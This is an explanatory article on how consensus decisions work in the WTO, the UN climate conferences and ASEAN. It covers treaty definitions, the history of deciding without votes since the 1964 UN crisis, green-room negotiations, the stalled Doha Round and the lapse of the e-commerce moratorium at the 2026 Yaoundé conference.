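# Consensus decision-making in the WTO, the UN climate negotiations and ASEAN

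## What does it mean to decide by consensus?

Consensus decision-making is a way for a group to settle a question without voting. Among governments, the term means more specifically that a proposal passes if no member in the room formally objects before the chair declares it adopted, usually with a stroke of the gavel. Members do not have to say they support it. Much of the United Nations system usually works this way, and the World Trade Organization, the UN climate conferences and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations almost always do.

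The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiate and supervise the rules on tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade. All of them sit in its top body, the Ministerial Conference, which meets at least once every two years, and in the General Council, which acts for the conference between meetings. The 1994 treaty that created the WTO, the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, makes the main trade agreements binding on every member, and a government that breaks them can face a formal dispute.

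The UN climate conferences, called Conferences of the Parties (COPs), are yearly meetings of the 197 states and the European Union that are parties to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The parties decide how countries report their emissions, how climate funds operate and what a new treaty should contain. A new treaty binds only the governments that ratify it, and most other COP decisions are not legally binding. In *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, the climate-policy scholar Joanna Depledge (2024) sees the COP's role shifting towards "political signalling", which means telling governments and businesses how fast and in what direction the world intends to decarbonise.

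The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its leaders and ministers issue declarations and work plans on security, trade and other subjects, and sign treaties. The treaties, most of them economic, bind the members that ratify them. The declarations and work plans are political commitments that no court enforces. Under ASEAN's charter, consultation and consensus are the basic way to make decisions.

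### The wording

A footnote to Article IX:1 of the WTO's founding agreement defines consensus. A WTO body counts as having decided by consensus if no member "present at the meeting when the decision is taken ...". A government therefore cannot block a decision if it sends nobody, or if its delegate stays silent or objects only informally. WTO members have lately been discussing new procedural rules for deadlocked decisions. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues that such rules could add notice periods or silence procedures but could not change the consensus standard itself.

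Unanimity is harder to reach than consensus because every member has to vote or declare in favour. (UN officials sometimes also call a vote unanimous if nobody votes no, even if some abstain.) The same WTO agreement has an example of the stricter test. An amendment to Article IX takes effect only when every member has accepted it by depositing a document with the Director-General. A government that does nothing therefore blocks the amendment, whereas under the footnote it would let a decision through. With 166 governments, some of them short of staff or distracted by a crisis at home, this is a large practical difference. Because the WTO's consensus rule is itself in Article IX, changing it would take something close to unanimity.

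Silence is harder to interpret than the legal rule suggests. In *Silence in WTO*, Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki point out that members sometimes stay silent because the organisation's growing workload leaves them unable to respond to everything, and sometimes do so deliberately, as a way of taking a position. A chair who hears no objection cannot tell which reason applies, but the text can be adopted either way.

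Under majority voting, by contrast, the chair counts supporters, and opponents lose if there are too few of them. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 put all these methods side by side. Its Article 161, in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, governs a 36-member council that oversees mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. In the original text the council settled procedure by simple majority, some matters of substance by two thirds and others by three quarters. The drafters kept consensus for the most sensitive questions, such as how to share the proceeds of seabed mining, and defined it as "the absence of any formal objection". (A later agreement, which the online law library ChanRobles reproduces, disapplied the two-thirds and three-quarters clauses but not the definition.)

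The drafters also specified what should happen before anyone objects, which the WTO footnote does not cover. Within 14 days of receiving a proposal, the council's president must find out whether anyone will formally object. If so, the president has three days to convene a conciliation committee of at most nine members, which then has 14 days to produce a text that no one will formally object to. If the committee fails, it must report the grounds of the opposition. Most bodies leave all of this to the chair's discretion.

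UN lawyers have repeatedly had to explain what consensus means, while acknowledging that no authoritative interpretation exists. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on international trade law, collected their opinions. The general understanding, which matches the two treaty texts, is that a decision is adopted by consensus when there is no vote and no formal objection. The lawyers added that adopting a decision by consensus rather than by vote does not change its legal status, so a binding decision is no less binding and a recommendation is still only a recommendation.

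Their opinions also show how the General Assembly differs from the climate talks and the WTO. Any Assembly member can demand a vote, and a formal objection to consensus has the same effect, so an objector may well be outvoted. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, and WTO members do not use theirs, so an objection in either body normally blocks or delays the proposal without a vote.

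### Disagreeing without blocking

Most governments that dislike a text never formally object to it. They have milder options, and much of the diplomacy at the end of a conference consists of steering unhappy delegations towards one of them.

Standing aside is the general term for disagreeing with a decision, often on the record, but letting it go through. Better Climate Governance's *Re-interpreting Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from a research project on the climate talks, proposed that chairs should openly ask states to do this. The chair would first ask the dissenters whether the others had properly heard their concerns, then whether they would stand aside, and only then whether their objection was serious enough to stop everyone else. Under the proposal, a state should formally object only if the decision would endanger the negotiations or its own continued participation, not merely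 because it prefers a different outcome. No UN body has such a threshold. In UN practice, as UNCITRAL records, the objecting delegation formulates its own grounds, and the objection counts whatever they are.

A state that stands aside can enter a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some or all of the text. It can also explain its position in a speech and ask for the speech to be included in the report. France did this in 1987, when the trade law commission sent a draft convention on bills of exchange to the General Assembly. The French delegate did not oppose adoption by consensus, but said that the draft had shortcomings that would discourage states from joining. A delegation can also announce that it is taking no part in the decision. UN lawyers then treat it as if it had been absent. Delegations that make no such announcement count as having joined the consensus.

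Finally, a state can ask the meeting only to take note of a text, which records that the text exists without adopting it. Governments care about these verbs. Depledge recounts that Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States were willing to note a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming at the 2018 climate conference in Katowice, but refused to let the parties "welcome" it, and the passage was dropped.

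Participants can disagree about whether a reservation amounts to an objection. In 1973 the trade law commission reported that it had unanimously adopted a decision on arbitration, although African members had entered reservations on one paragraph. African governments later told another UN body that there had been no consensus on that paragraph.

### Where the practice came from

The UN Charter provides for voting, and the main body of the General Assembly's rules does not mention consensus. The habit of deciding without votes owes a lot to a dispute over unpaid peacekeeping contributions. By 1961, according to *Consensus and Authority Behind United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (2009), members owed substantial arrears for two peacekeeping operations, in the Middle East and the Congo. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly.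 The United States wanted to apply the article, and the Soviet Union was among the debtors. Any vote would have forced a ruling on which members could take part.

So when the Assembly met in December 1964, delegations agreed to take only decisions that nobody opposed. The president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, would describe a proposal, ask whether anyone objected and, if no one did, declare it agreed. A United Nations table of the session's resolutions lists even the one that established the UN Conference on Trade and Development, on 30 December 1964, as adopted without a vote.

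In February 1965 Albania demanded a return to the normal rules and a roll-call vote. NZPA-Reuter's *Move To Force Vote In U.N* reported a burst of applause for the proposal. Two days later, at the UN General Assembly's *1330th Plenary Meeting* (1965), the president, Quaison-Sackey, ruled that there was a consensus against reopening the matter, although the Albanian delegate, Halim Budo, was openly objecting. Budo appealed against the ruling, which forced a vote. Ninety-seven members backed the president and 13 abstained. Despite the earlier applause, only Mauritania voted with Albania.

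The members settled the underlying dispute that summer. At the UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965), they agreed not to raise Article 19 over the two operations, to seek voluntary contributions and to return to the ordinary rules. The British delegate, Lord Caradon, thanked the president for leading them through a "vast voteless wilderness". Hardly anyone at that point presented deciding without a vote as an improvement.

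UN bodies still went back to deciding by agreement, this time by choice. UNCITRAL agreed at its first session, in 1968, to decide by consensus as far as possible and to vote otherwise. By 2007 it had held one formal vote, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. In 1971 the General Assembly endorsed consensus as desirable where it helps to settle differences for good. At the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, developing countries could outvote the big maritime powers but could not make them ratify the result. The delegations therefore adopted a "gentleman's agreement" not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted every effort at consensus. They kept to it for more than eight years. At the end the United States, which has never joined the convention, asked for a vote on the finished text, and it passed by 130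 to 4 with 17 abstentions.

### Why agreement needs explaining

A simple calculation shows how demanding the consensus rule is. Suppose each member independently accepts a text with probability 0.99. The chance that all *n* members accept it is then 0.99ⁿ.

| Body | Members | Chance that all accept | Risk of refusal per member that still leaves a 90% chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | 11 | 0.90 | about 1 in 105 |
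| WTO | 166 | 0.19 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| UN climate conference | 198 | 0.14 | about 1 in 1,900 |

A text that each government is almost certain to accept would thus fail six times out of seven at a climate conference. Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would almost certainly pass. Even if each party's chance of accepting fell to 0.8, about 40 of the 198 parties would refuse on average, well short of the 67 needed to defeat it.

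Yet climate conferences adopt many decisions every year, so it must be wrong to assume that parties decide independently. Governments coordinate. If the 198 parties moved as 15 solid blocs, each accepting with probability 0.99, the chance of agreement would be 0.86 instead of 0.14. Governments also watch each other, and objecting alone is unpleasant, as Albania found. In the same debate the Saudi delegate explained why small countries had gone along with the no-vote procedure: "peace sometimes demanded from us the price of conformity". A second objector makes it easier for a third to object. States also carry different weight. WilmerHale's *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto, although the rule gives one to each of them.

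Consensus also works against agreement because any member can block a text by objecting. Even a government that is content with the text therefore has a reason to threaten an objection in the hope of winning concessions. UN lawyers have warned that under a pure consensus rule one participant can "hold the others to ransom".

Negotiators can also change the probability of 0.99, since they can rewrite the text and a sensible chair does not present it until the objections have gone. One way to remove objections is to combine measures into a package. Suppose one country gains 3 from a first measure and loses 1 from a second, while another country loses 1 from the first and gains 3 from the second. Each measure alone would meet an objection, but the two together leave each country 2 better off. Countries drop other objections in return for money or a promise on an unrelated matter, or after a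 call from one head of government to another.

The easiest way to reach consensus is to weaken the wording until nobody minds enough to object. In Glasgow in 2021, Depledge writes, the parties changed the "phaseout" of coal to "phase down" in a last-minute huddle, after objections mainly from China, India and South Africa. Switzerland and others protested but did not block the change. The following year, a Bangladeshi delegate complained that consensus was producing "lowest common denominator" outcomes. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, acknowledges this criticism but adds that consensus may make a decision more likely to pass at all. A government that would have to vote no in a roll call can sometimes keep quiet instead. When negotiators cannot find acceptable wording, they can leave the disagreement in the text. In 1972 UNCITRAL could not agree on parts of a draft convention on time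 limits for claims in international sales, so it put the disputed provisions in square brackets and sent the draft to a later conference.

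## How does the WTO reach consensus?

Under the WTO's founding treaty, members who cannot reach consensus should vote. The general rule, in the WTO's *Article IX Decision-Making*, is that each member has one vote and a majority of the votes cast decides. The European Union has as many votes as it has member states in the WTO. Other clauses of the treaty set higher thresholds for particular decisions.

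| Decision | Article | Majority | Members needed out of 166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matters | IX:1 | Over half of the votes cast | Depends on turnout |
| Binding interpretation of an agreement | IX:2 | Three quarters of all members | 125 |
| Waiver, which excuses a member from an obligation | IX:3 | Three quarters of all members | 125 |
| Sending an amendment to governments for acceptance | X:1 | Two thirds of all members | 111 |
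| Admitting a new member | XII:2 | Two thirds of all members | 111 |

Members have hardly ever used these voting provisions, but they did in 1995, the WTO's first year. On 31 July the General Council put Ecuador's application for membership to a postal ballot, the Geneva journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan reported in *Ecuador's Accession for Ballot* (1995). Two thirds of the 105 members had to accept it within 30 days, so Ecuador needed 70 yes votes. The council also sent out waiver requests from Bangladesh, Jamaica, Morocco and four other countries, each of which needed the approval of three quarters of the members.

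In November the council changed the procedure. Under its decision (WTO 1995), the council would seek consensus on waivers and accessions, and vote only if that failed. Any member could still ask for a vote. Absence would count as having no objection, so a government that objected to a request should attend. In the postal ballot, by contrast, not voting had counted against the applicant. The council used the new procedure the same day to admit Grenada, Papua New Guinea, Qatar, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

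The members were returning to a practice from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty under which governments negotiated tariffs before the WTO existed. WilmerHale notes that the GATT provided only for voting and did not contain the word "consensus". Governments nevertheless moved from voting to consensus, and the drafters of the WTO agreement wrote the practice into Article IX, under which members "continue" it. In *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*, Footer believes the WTO deliberately preserved GATT law and practice.

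Nobody calls for a vote, probably because a three-quarters majority could leave out the United States, China and the entire European Union, and outvoting them would be of little use if they then declined to apply the result. Small members also have a reason to avoid a vote, since each would give up the power to block a decision in exchange for one vote in 166.

### From proposal to gavel

A text usually starts as a written proposal from one member or a coalition. The chair of the relevant committee or negotiating group listens to the reactions and eventually writes a draft, with unsettled wording in square brackets. Chairs are normally national delegates. Under guidelines that the General Council adopted in January 1995, they should be acceptable to the whole membership and usually serve for a year. Under guidance from 2002, they should be impartial and report either a consensus or the different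 positions (Vahini Naidu, *WTO Reform*, 2025). Drafting still gives a chair a good deal of influence, because delegations then mostly argue about changes to the chair's text.

The chair then consults delegations individually, in twos or threes, or in groups of 20 to 30 of the most interested, according to the WTO's guide to its organisation. Diplomats call the private talks "confessionals". In them, a minister can mention a possible concession to the director-general without revealing it to a rival. *The Nine-Day Misadventure of the Most Favored Nations*, by the journalist Paul Blustein (2008), recounts that in July 2008 the director-general, Pascal Lamy, asked ministers from seven leading members separately how far they were willing to move. Lamy concluded from their answers that the chance of success was "maybe 15 percent".

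The hardest points go to a green room, an informal meeting of 20 to 40 delegations. If they agree, the text moves to an informal meeting of all heads of delegation, where members that were not in the green room can still demand changes. At the formal meeting, which comes last, delegations put their positions on the record, and the chair asks for objections and strikes the gavel. The formal meeting can be shorter than the informal one before it. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the timetable for the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, gave heads of delegation three hours on the final morning to review all the documents and ministers one hour to adopt them.

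In practice, a text may go back and forth between these meetings many times. The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the WTO, reported that for the July 2008 talks Lamy scheduled meetings of the whole membership in the mornings and of the green room in the afternoons.

### Who gets into the green room

The name "Green Room" comes from the director-general's conference room in Geneva, which once had green decor, but delegates now use it for similar meetings elsewhere. The director-general or the minister chairing a conference decides whom to invite. *Have Majors and GATT Learnt Lessons of Montreal?* (Raghavan 1988) lists the usual guests of the GATT years, including the United States, the European Community, Canada, Japan, Australia, Switzerland, Hungary and one Nordic country. It also lists India, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Egypt, Tanzania, Jamaica and a few East Asian economies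 from the developing world. Nobody published the criteria for invitations. At a meeting in Montreal in 1988, a delegate from a small developing country sat in the corridor and pretended not to care. He later admitted that nobody told the uninvited delegates the time or place, and that he expected to be chased out if he went in.

Coalitions have made the selection less arbitrary. According to the WTO's guide, virtually every member belongs to at least one coalition in agriculture, so a meeting of the coordinators can in principle represent everybody. The African Group's coordinator, for example, takes the group's common position into the room and reports back to the African members outside. In July 2008, according to Agence Europe's *153 member countries so close yet so far from agreement* (2008), 35 ministers spoke for groups that included the Cairns Group of farm exporters and the least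 developed countries. The arrangement works better for defending an agreed position than for bargaining, because a coordinator who receives an unexpected offer cannot easily accept it on behalf of 40 governments that have not seen it.

Exclusion became a public issue at the ministerial conference in Seattle in 1999. African, Caribbean and Latin American ministers protested that they were being left out of the real negotiations and threatened to withhold consensus. The conference ended without launching a new trade round. It might well have failed even if these ministers had been included. In *Triangulating the World Trade Organization*, Charnovitz (2002) attributes the outcome in large part to members' disagreement over which new issues to negotiate.

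The WTO's guide acknowledges that delegations had sometimes felt that compromises were being struck behind their backs in green-room meetings. After Seattle, chairs took more care to report back to the full membership, and the 2002 guidance set out how chairs should behave, but uninvited members still had no right to attend the meetings.

Critics also objected to how officials talked about agreement. The Third World Network's *Memorandum on the Need to Improve Internal Transparency and Participation* complains that consensus has a double meaning. It says that when the major developed countries agree, officials speak of an "emerging consensus" and press everyone else to join it, but when most members agree and one or a few major countries do not, there is no consensus. The second part of this complaint merely describes the consensus rule, but the first has more force because a small country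 that objects late to a text others already treat as settled is blamed for wrecking it.

About 70 trade ministers came to Geneva in July 2008, but even the green room of 35 proved too large, and its members mostly repeated familiar positions. After two days Lamy suspended it (Khor 2008, in *Trade*) and moved the talks to a group of seven: the United States, the European Union, Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and China. Lamy reasoned that if these seven could not agree, the others had no chance, and Blustein finds this reasoning sensible. Lamy also promised to submit any deal to the full membership.

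According to the Third World Network, most of the other ministers, who had travelled across the world at his invitation, now had little to do. The WTO's *The July 2008 package* (2008) justified the small meeting by saying that a breakthrough needed a group of ministers "representing all interests in the negotiations". The 35 fairly matched that description, but the seven included no African country and none of the least developed. The seven never reached a deal, so the rest of the membership had nothing to accept or reject.

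### Equal votes, unequal markets

The formal equality of members may not mean much if a few governments do the bargaining. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) distinguishes two kinds of bargaining under the consensus rule. When governments bargain within the rules, he argues, nobody ends up worse off and the gains are shared fairly evenly. When they use power from outside the rules, they "invisibly" weight the process, so the result favours the strong and may leave some members worse off than before, although no one objects. Steinberg concludes that governments launched trade rounds by bargaining within the rules and closed them by using outside power, with the United States and the European Community dominating the agenda. He calls the consensus rule "organized hypocrisy" because members can profess sovereign equality while acting on their unequal power.

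His theory also explains why powerful governments accept the consensus rule. To set the agenda, they need to know what other governments want and will tolerate, and they learn this through consensus bargaining. The confessionals are one obvious source of this information.

The outside power comes mainly from market size. Losing access to a large market hurts an exporter more than losing a small one, so a government with a large market can make bigger threats and more attractive promises. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) puts the American share of GATT members' combined output at about 65% in the GATT's early years. By 1973 that share had fallen below 40% and the European Community's had passed 20%. The United States and the Community began to consult regularly, often brought in Canada and Japan, and presented the other members with the result.

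Steinberg's main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations from 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. The big traders wanted every participant to accept all the new agreements, including several that most developing countries had previously refused. But the old GATT's most-favoured-nation rule obliged each member to give every other member its best tariff terms, so a developing country could reject the new agreements and still keep its access to American and European markets.

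In 1991 American and European negotiators agreed on a way round this, which they called "the power play". They would withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a new treaty, the GATT of 1994, which had the same substance but was legally separate. This would end their old most-favoured-nation obligations, and the new ones would benefit only countries that accepted the entire WTO package.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 1 from the new rules on textiles and loses 3 from the new rules on patents. If it can refuse and keep what it has, it should, because the package would leave it 2 worse off. But if refusing would lose it 10 in exports to the two largest markets, it should accept, and its delegate will stay silent when the chair asks for objections. So a consensus suggests that every government preferred the text to the consequences of blocking it or staying out, though some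 may still be worse off than before the talks began.

*Closing the Uruguay Round* (Simmonds, 1994) records that the negotiators adopted the principal texts, about 550 pages, by consensus on 15 December 1993. A participant's memoir in *The Wilson Quarterly* (2015) attributes this to the enormous scope of the talks, which gave all 116 participants a stake in their success. That friendlier explanation is compatible with pressure from the two largest markets. Many countries had something to gain from the package, and they also knew what those markets could do if they refused it. The plan's effect is harder to measure than its existence is to establish, because nobody can observe which governments would have accepted the package anyway.

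### When smaller members said no

Five Latin American countries halted the Uruguay Round at its midterm review in Montreal in December 1988. The United States and the European Community could not agree on farm subsidies, so they proposed sending agriculture back to Geneva unresolved and moving ahead on textiles, patents and other subjects on which they largely agreed. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, all of which cared about farm exports, replied in the green room that everything else would then have to go back to Geneva unresolved too.

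Argentina had been threatening this for some time, according to Raghavan, but the major powers had not taken it seriously. Clayton Yeutter, the American trade representative, said he was surprised that the five would do it at a meeting chaired by a Latin American, Uruguay's finance minister Ricardo Zerbino. Zerbino took this as a slur on his impartiality, and Yeutter reportedly apologised. The five did not give way, so the meeting put its results on hold until April 1989 and sent the unresolved subjects to the director-general for further consultations. A GATT diplomat told Raghavan that until then people had assumed only the United States and the European Community could really say no.

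This is hard to explain with a simple version of Steinberg's theory, because Uruguay and Colombia had small markets. But the five acted together, they were in the room, and the big traders badly wanted agreements on the subjects they were holding up. To prevent a partial deal, they relied on the idea of a single undertaking, which means that all parts of a round are agreed together or not at all. Three years later, in the power play, the Americans and Europeans used the same idea against the developing countries, so that refusing any part meant refusing the whole, with consequences that few could bear. Montreal was also a halfway review, whereas Steinberg claims that power decides how rounds close.

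By 2009 Steinberg himself was describing developing countries as "effective veto-players". One of his two main reasons was that their coalitions had learned to bundle issues. A coalition with a single demand is easy to split, because a rich country can offer one member a better deal on something else, but a common position on many issues gives each member a reason to stay.

Steinberg thought that nobody could repeat the power play, partly because the United States and Europe had signed trade agreements with dozens of countries that contained their own most-favoured-nation promises. If the two powers left the WTO the way they had planned to leave the GATT, these partners would still have access to their markets.

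The inner circle in Geneva, known as the "Quad", had also changed. Brazil and India had replaced Japan and Canada alongside the United States and the European Community. Market size still helps to explain who gets in, which supports Steinberg's original argument. But large members that disagree can block each other, and a coalition of smaller members can block them all. Steinberg judged that developing countries could stop proposals but could not force rich countries to adopt theirs.

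### The defence of small meetings

The strongest argument for green rooms is practical. If each of 166 members spoke for five minutes on a draft, one round of comments would take nearly 14 hours before anyone had replied. People also behave differently in front of an audience. According to the WTO's guide, members find it virtually impossible to change their positions voluntarily in a meeting of the full membership, and no one has found a way to reach consensus on difficult issues without smaller meetings. The guide adds that the full membership must still approve the result and would resist a small group's attempt to impose its will.

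That last safeguard works only if a government knows what is in the text and has somebody there to object. *Trade-Related Agenda, Development and Equity (T.R.A.D.E.)* points out that the consensus method assumes developing countries are present and informed at all meetings, which many of them cannot manage. The WTO's secretariat has neither the mandate nor the means to fill the gap. A delegation of two or three people may therefore have a full legal veto but no realistic opportunity to use it. This is a good reason to want published criteria for invitations, early circulation of texts and some way for uninvited members to listen, though it does not show that all members should draft together.

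After members discussed decision-making at a one-day retreat, the chair of the General Council suggested guidance for green rooms, listening rooms for members outside them and "reasonable representation of all interests", according to the trade newsletter WTTL. He also suggested that members who cannot join a consensus should explain why.

The old complaints returned in 2025 over talks on reforming the WTO. The General Council's chair had appointed a facilitator, the Norwegian ambassador Petter Ølberg, who met about 20 delegations at a time. Naidu, who works for the South Centre, objected that there were no criteria for taking part and no official record, and that the format closely resembled a green room. Ølberg said he kept no record in order to encourage candour, but members outside the room then had to rely on his account of what others had said, and several developing countries complained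 that he had not reported their statements accurately. He circulated nearly twelve pages on a Friday for a meeting of all members the following Tuesday.

In a second note, also called *WTO Reform*, Naidu (2025) added in December that no plenary had ever reviewed the short papers the facilitator was working from. A listening room that several delegations had requested months earlier was opening only that week. Naidu wrote these notes to help developing countries prepare their positions, and so argues for one side, but many of the procedural points come from the facilitator's own documents.

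The dispute intensified before the Yaoundé conference. Ølberg's draft was the only reform text in the official package for ministers, although the EU and Paraguay had submitted comparable drafts. India and the United States asked whether members' submissions would also go to ministers, and the director-general indicated that they would not. According to one document in the package, ministers were invited to consider the draft; according to another, they would "finalize" it. The General Council's chair acknowledged in his cover note that the drafts "do not enjoy Members' consensus".

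Naidu also criticised the choice of the six ministers who would lead the discussions, saying they all came from countries that favoured a detailed reform plan. The timetable left no time to negotiate changes between the Friday evening session and Sunday's final review. The director-general said orally that the facilitators would gather ministers in smaller groups during Saturday's lunch break and other gaps. No document mentioned these meetings or how the facilitators would choose whom to invite, and small delegations already had sessions on fisheries, agriculture and development to attend that day.

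## Why have WTO negotiations stalled?

WTO members have started only one full trade round since the organisation opened in 1995, and they have not finished it. Ministers launched it in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001 and planned to complete it by the start of 2005. It covered about 20 subjects, including farm subsidies, industrial tariffs, services and customs procedures. The Doha declaration made nearly all of these subjects part of a "single undertaking", which meant members had to agree on them together or not at all.

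In a single undertaking, no part of a deal takes effect until every part is agreed. This protects a country that exports food and cuts its industrial tariffs only because its partners will open their farm markets in return. If the industrial deal took effect first, the partners might no longer open those markets. But the rule also allows a government that accepts 19 of 20 subjects to block them all by objecting to the last. Governments also have a reason to delay agreement on easy subjects, because they can trade it for concessions on others. If each of 20 subjects independently had a 90% chance of agreement, the whole package would have a 12% chance, though such trades should improve the odds.

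### How the Doha Round broke down

The first big failure came in Cancún in September 2003. The European Union, Japan and South Korea wanted new rules on foreign investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures. The Doha declaration required an "explicit consensus" on how to negotiate these four subjects before talks could begin, and many African and other poor countries refused to give it. On the last day the EU offered to drop some of the four. African ministers still rejected all four, while South Korea wanted to keep them all. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, then closed the conference.

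Ministers had not yet begun the final bargaining on farm trade, where a new coalition that included Brazil, India and China opposed the United States and the EU. They might well have failed to agree on that too. In 2004 members dropped three of the four disputed subjects and kept the fourth, customs procedures, which trade officials call trade facilitation.

In July 2008 the group of seven that Lamy had picked came much closer to a deal. Their talks broke down over the special safeguard mechanism, which would have let a developing country temporarily raise a farm tariff when imports surged or prices fell. The seven disagreed about when a country could go above the tariff ceiling it had accepted before the Doha Round. Lamy's draft allowed this once imports were 40% above their average for the previous three years. India, with China's support, wanted a threshold of roughly 10 to 15%, and the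 American trade representative, Susan Schwab, refused to go that low.

Both sides had a serious argument. Imports that grow at a steady 5% a year are always about 10% above their average for the previous three years, so a 10% threshold could penalise ordinary growth in trade. Steady growth would have to be about 19% a year to reach Lamy's threshold, and India's trade minister, Kamal Nath, argued that poor farmers would already have been harmed by the time imports reached it. The dispute also divided developing countries. Paraguay and Uruguay, which sell food to other developing countries, opposed a low threshold, and Brazil had accepted Lamy's compromise.

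Lamy said afterwards that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on his list and that the talks had failed on the nineteenth. Negotiators never reached the twentieth, cotton. Under the single undertaking, none of the 18 could take effect.

Members then tried to reach smaller agreements. In December 2013, in Bali, ministers approved an agreement on trade facilitation, which covers customs procedures. They also gave developing countries temporary protection from legal challenges when they bought food at government-set prices for public stocks. The General Council was supposed to adopt a protocol adding the customs agreement to the WTO's rules by 31 July 2014.

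India's newly elected government refused to accept the protocol until members did more about food stocks. Only a few governments, such as Cuba and Venezuela, openly supported India's position. India did not object to the customs rules themselves, but adopting the protocol required a second consensus, which gave India another chance to bargain. In November the United States and India agreed that the legal protection would last until members found a permanent solution. The General Council adopted that agreement and the protocol together on 27 November.

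By the Nairobi conference of December 2015, members could no longer agree on whether the Doha Round still existed. India and many African countries wanted to continue on the basis of the Doha declaration, while the United States and the EU wanted to move on. The ministers adopted by consensus a text recording that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates and that others did not. They also agreed to abolish export subsidies for farm products, so they could still settle parts of the agenda.

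### The agreements that passed

The trade facilitation agreement came into force in 2017. It mainly requires countries to publish customs rules and release goods faster, which benefits the importing country as well as the exporter. Each developing country can decide when it is ready for a particular obligation and ask for help with it.

In June 2022, after two decades of talks, ministers also adopted an agreement on fisheries subsidies. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing depleted stocks without efforts to restore them and for unregulated fishing on the high seas, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, an analysis by the sustainable-development think tank IISD. Ministers reached agreement by leaving out the hardest part, a limit on the subsidies that build up oversized fleets. The agreement took effect in September 2025 and will lapse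 after four years unless members adopt the missing rules or the General Council decides to keep it.

The trade facilitation and fisheries agreements both passed without the rest of the Doha Round, which suggests that splitting up a package can help. But they are a biased sample. Members chose trade facilitation because it was relatively easy, and they made the fisheries agreement easier to reach by removing the most contentious rules.

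### Yaoundé, March 2026

In Yaoundé, members failed to renew a promise, first made in 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streamed films. They had always treated this moratorium as temporary and usually renewed it every two years. According to TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium*, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated that developing countries could have lost $10 billion in tariff revenue in 2017. An OECD study found that sales taxes on imported digital services could largely replace this revenue.

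The United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in a video message that the US was "not interested in another temporary extension" (Nandi, *WTO debates five-year extension of global ban on ecommerce tariffs*). India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that even continuing the moratorium needed "careful reconsideration", because members had no common understanding of what it covered. Brazil proposed an extension until the next ministerial conference, along with a committee on digital trade.

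On the final Sunday, diplomats drafted a compromise of four years plus a one-year buffer, ending in 2031. Brazil and Türkiye refused it, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US vows to seek WTO alternatives*. Brazil offered four years with a review halfway through, but this did not win enough support either. India had appeared ready to accept four years, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

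The conference ended at about 1 a.m. on Monday, 12 hours late, and the moratorium lapsed. Reuters called this the first lapse in 28 years. But the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, pointed out that the moratorium had also lapsed after Seattle in 1999, until ministers restored it at Doha (AFP, *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Governments may now charge duties but do not have to.

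Brazil gave three reasons at the final session for objecting to the five-year text, according to the Third World Network's *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (Goh, 2026). It said that five years would break with the practice of two-year renewals, that nobody had defined "electronic transmissions", and that a long moratorium would restrict developing countries' digital policies. Diplomatic sources told AFP that Brazil was really protesting at the lack of progress on agriculture. That explanation is more convincing, because Brazil had itself offered four years, which would also have broken with the two-year practice. Its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, had told the conference the day before that agriculture had made less progress than any other sector in the WTO's 30 years and that this could not continue.

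### Who was to blame?

A US official told Reuters that the dispute was "Brazil and Turkey v 164 members", according to The Straits Times' version of the report, *WTO suffers fresh blow as reform push hits a wall*. A Brazilian diplomat replied that "the U.S. wanted the sky". The US trade representative's office later repeated the claim that 164 members had supported the package. There was no vote, so the figure presumably includes every government that did not object, even those that had argued against a long extension before giving way.

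Goh blames the United States, citing participants from Africa, South America and Asia who said on background that Washington had tied progress on other subjects to the moratorium. Goh also reports that American officials apparently told African governments that renewal of a US trade-preference programme, the African Growth and Opportunity Act, depended on their accepting a permanent moratorium. This serious allegation comes from an advocacy group using unnamed sources, but another diplomat told Reuters that Greer had made delegates "uncomfortable" by warning of consequences if they did not agree to a long extension.

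Brazil and Türkiye refused the last compromise, and the United States would not accept the usual two-year renewal. If the facilitator had proposed a simple two-year renewal, the United States would probably have been the one to block it. Under consensus, whoever writes the final text has a lot of influence over which member appears to be the obstructor.

When ministers failed to agree on the moratorium, several other decisions failed too. The most important was a declaration and work plan on reforming the WTO, which was the main business of the conference. Ministers had agreed on its direction after several long nights, IISD reports. But the United States would accept it only if the moratorium ran for more than two years, according to Bruegel.

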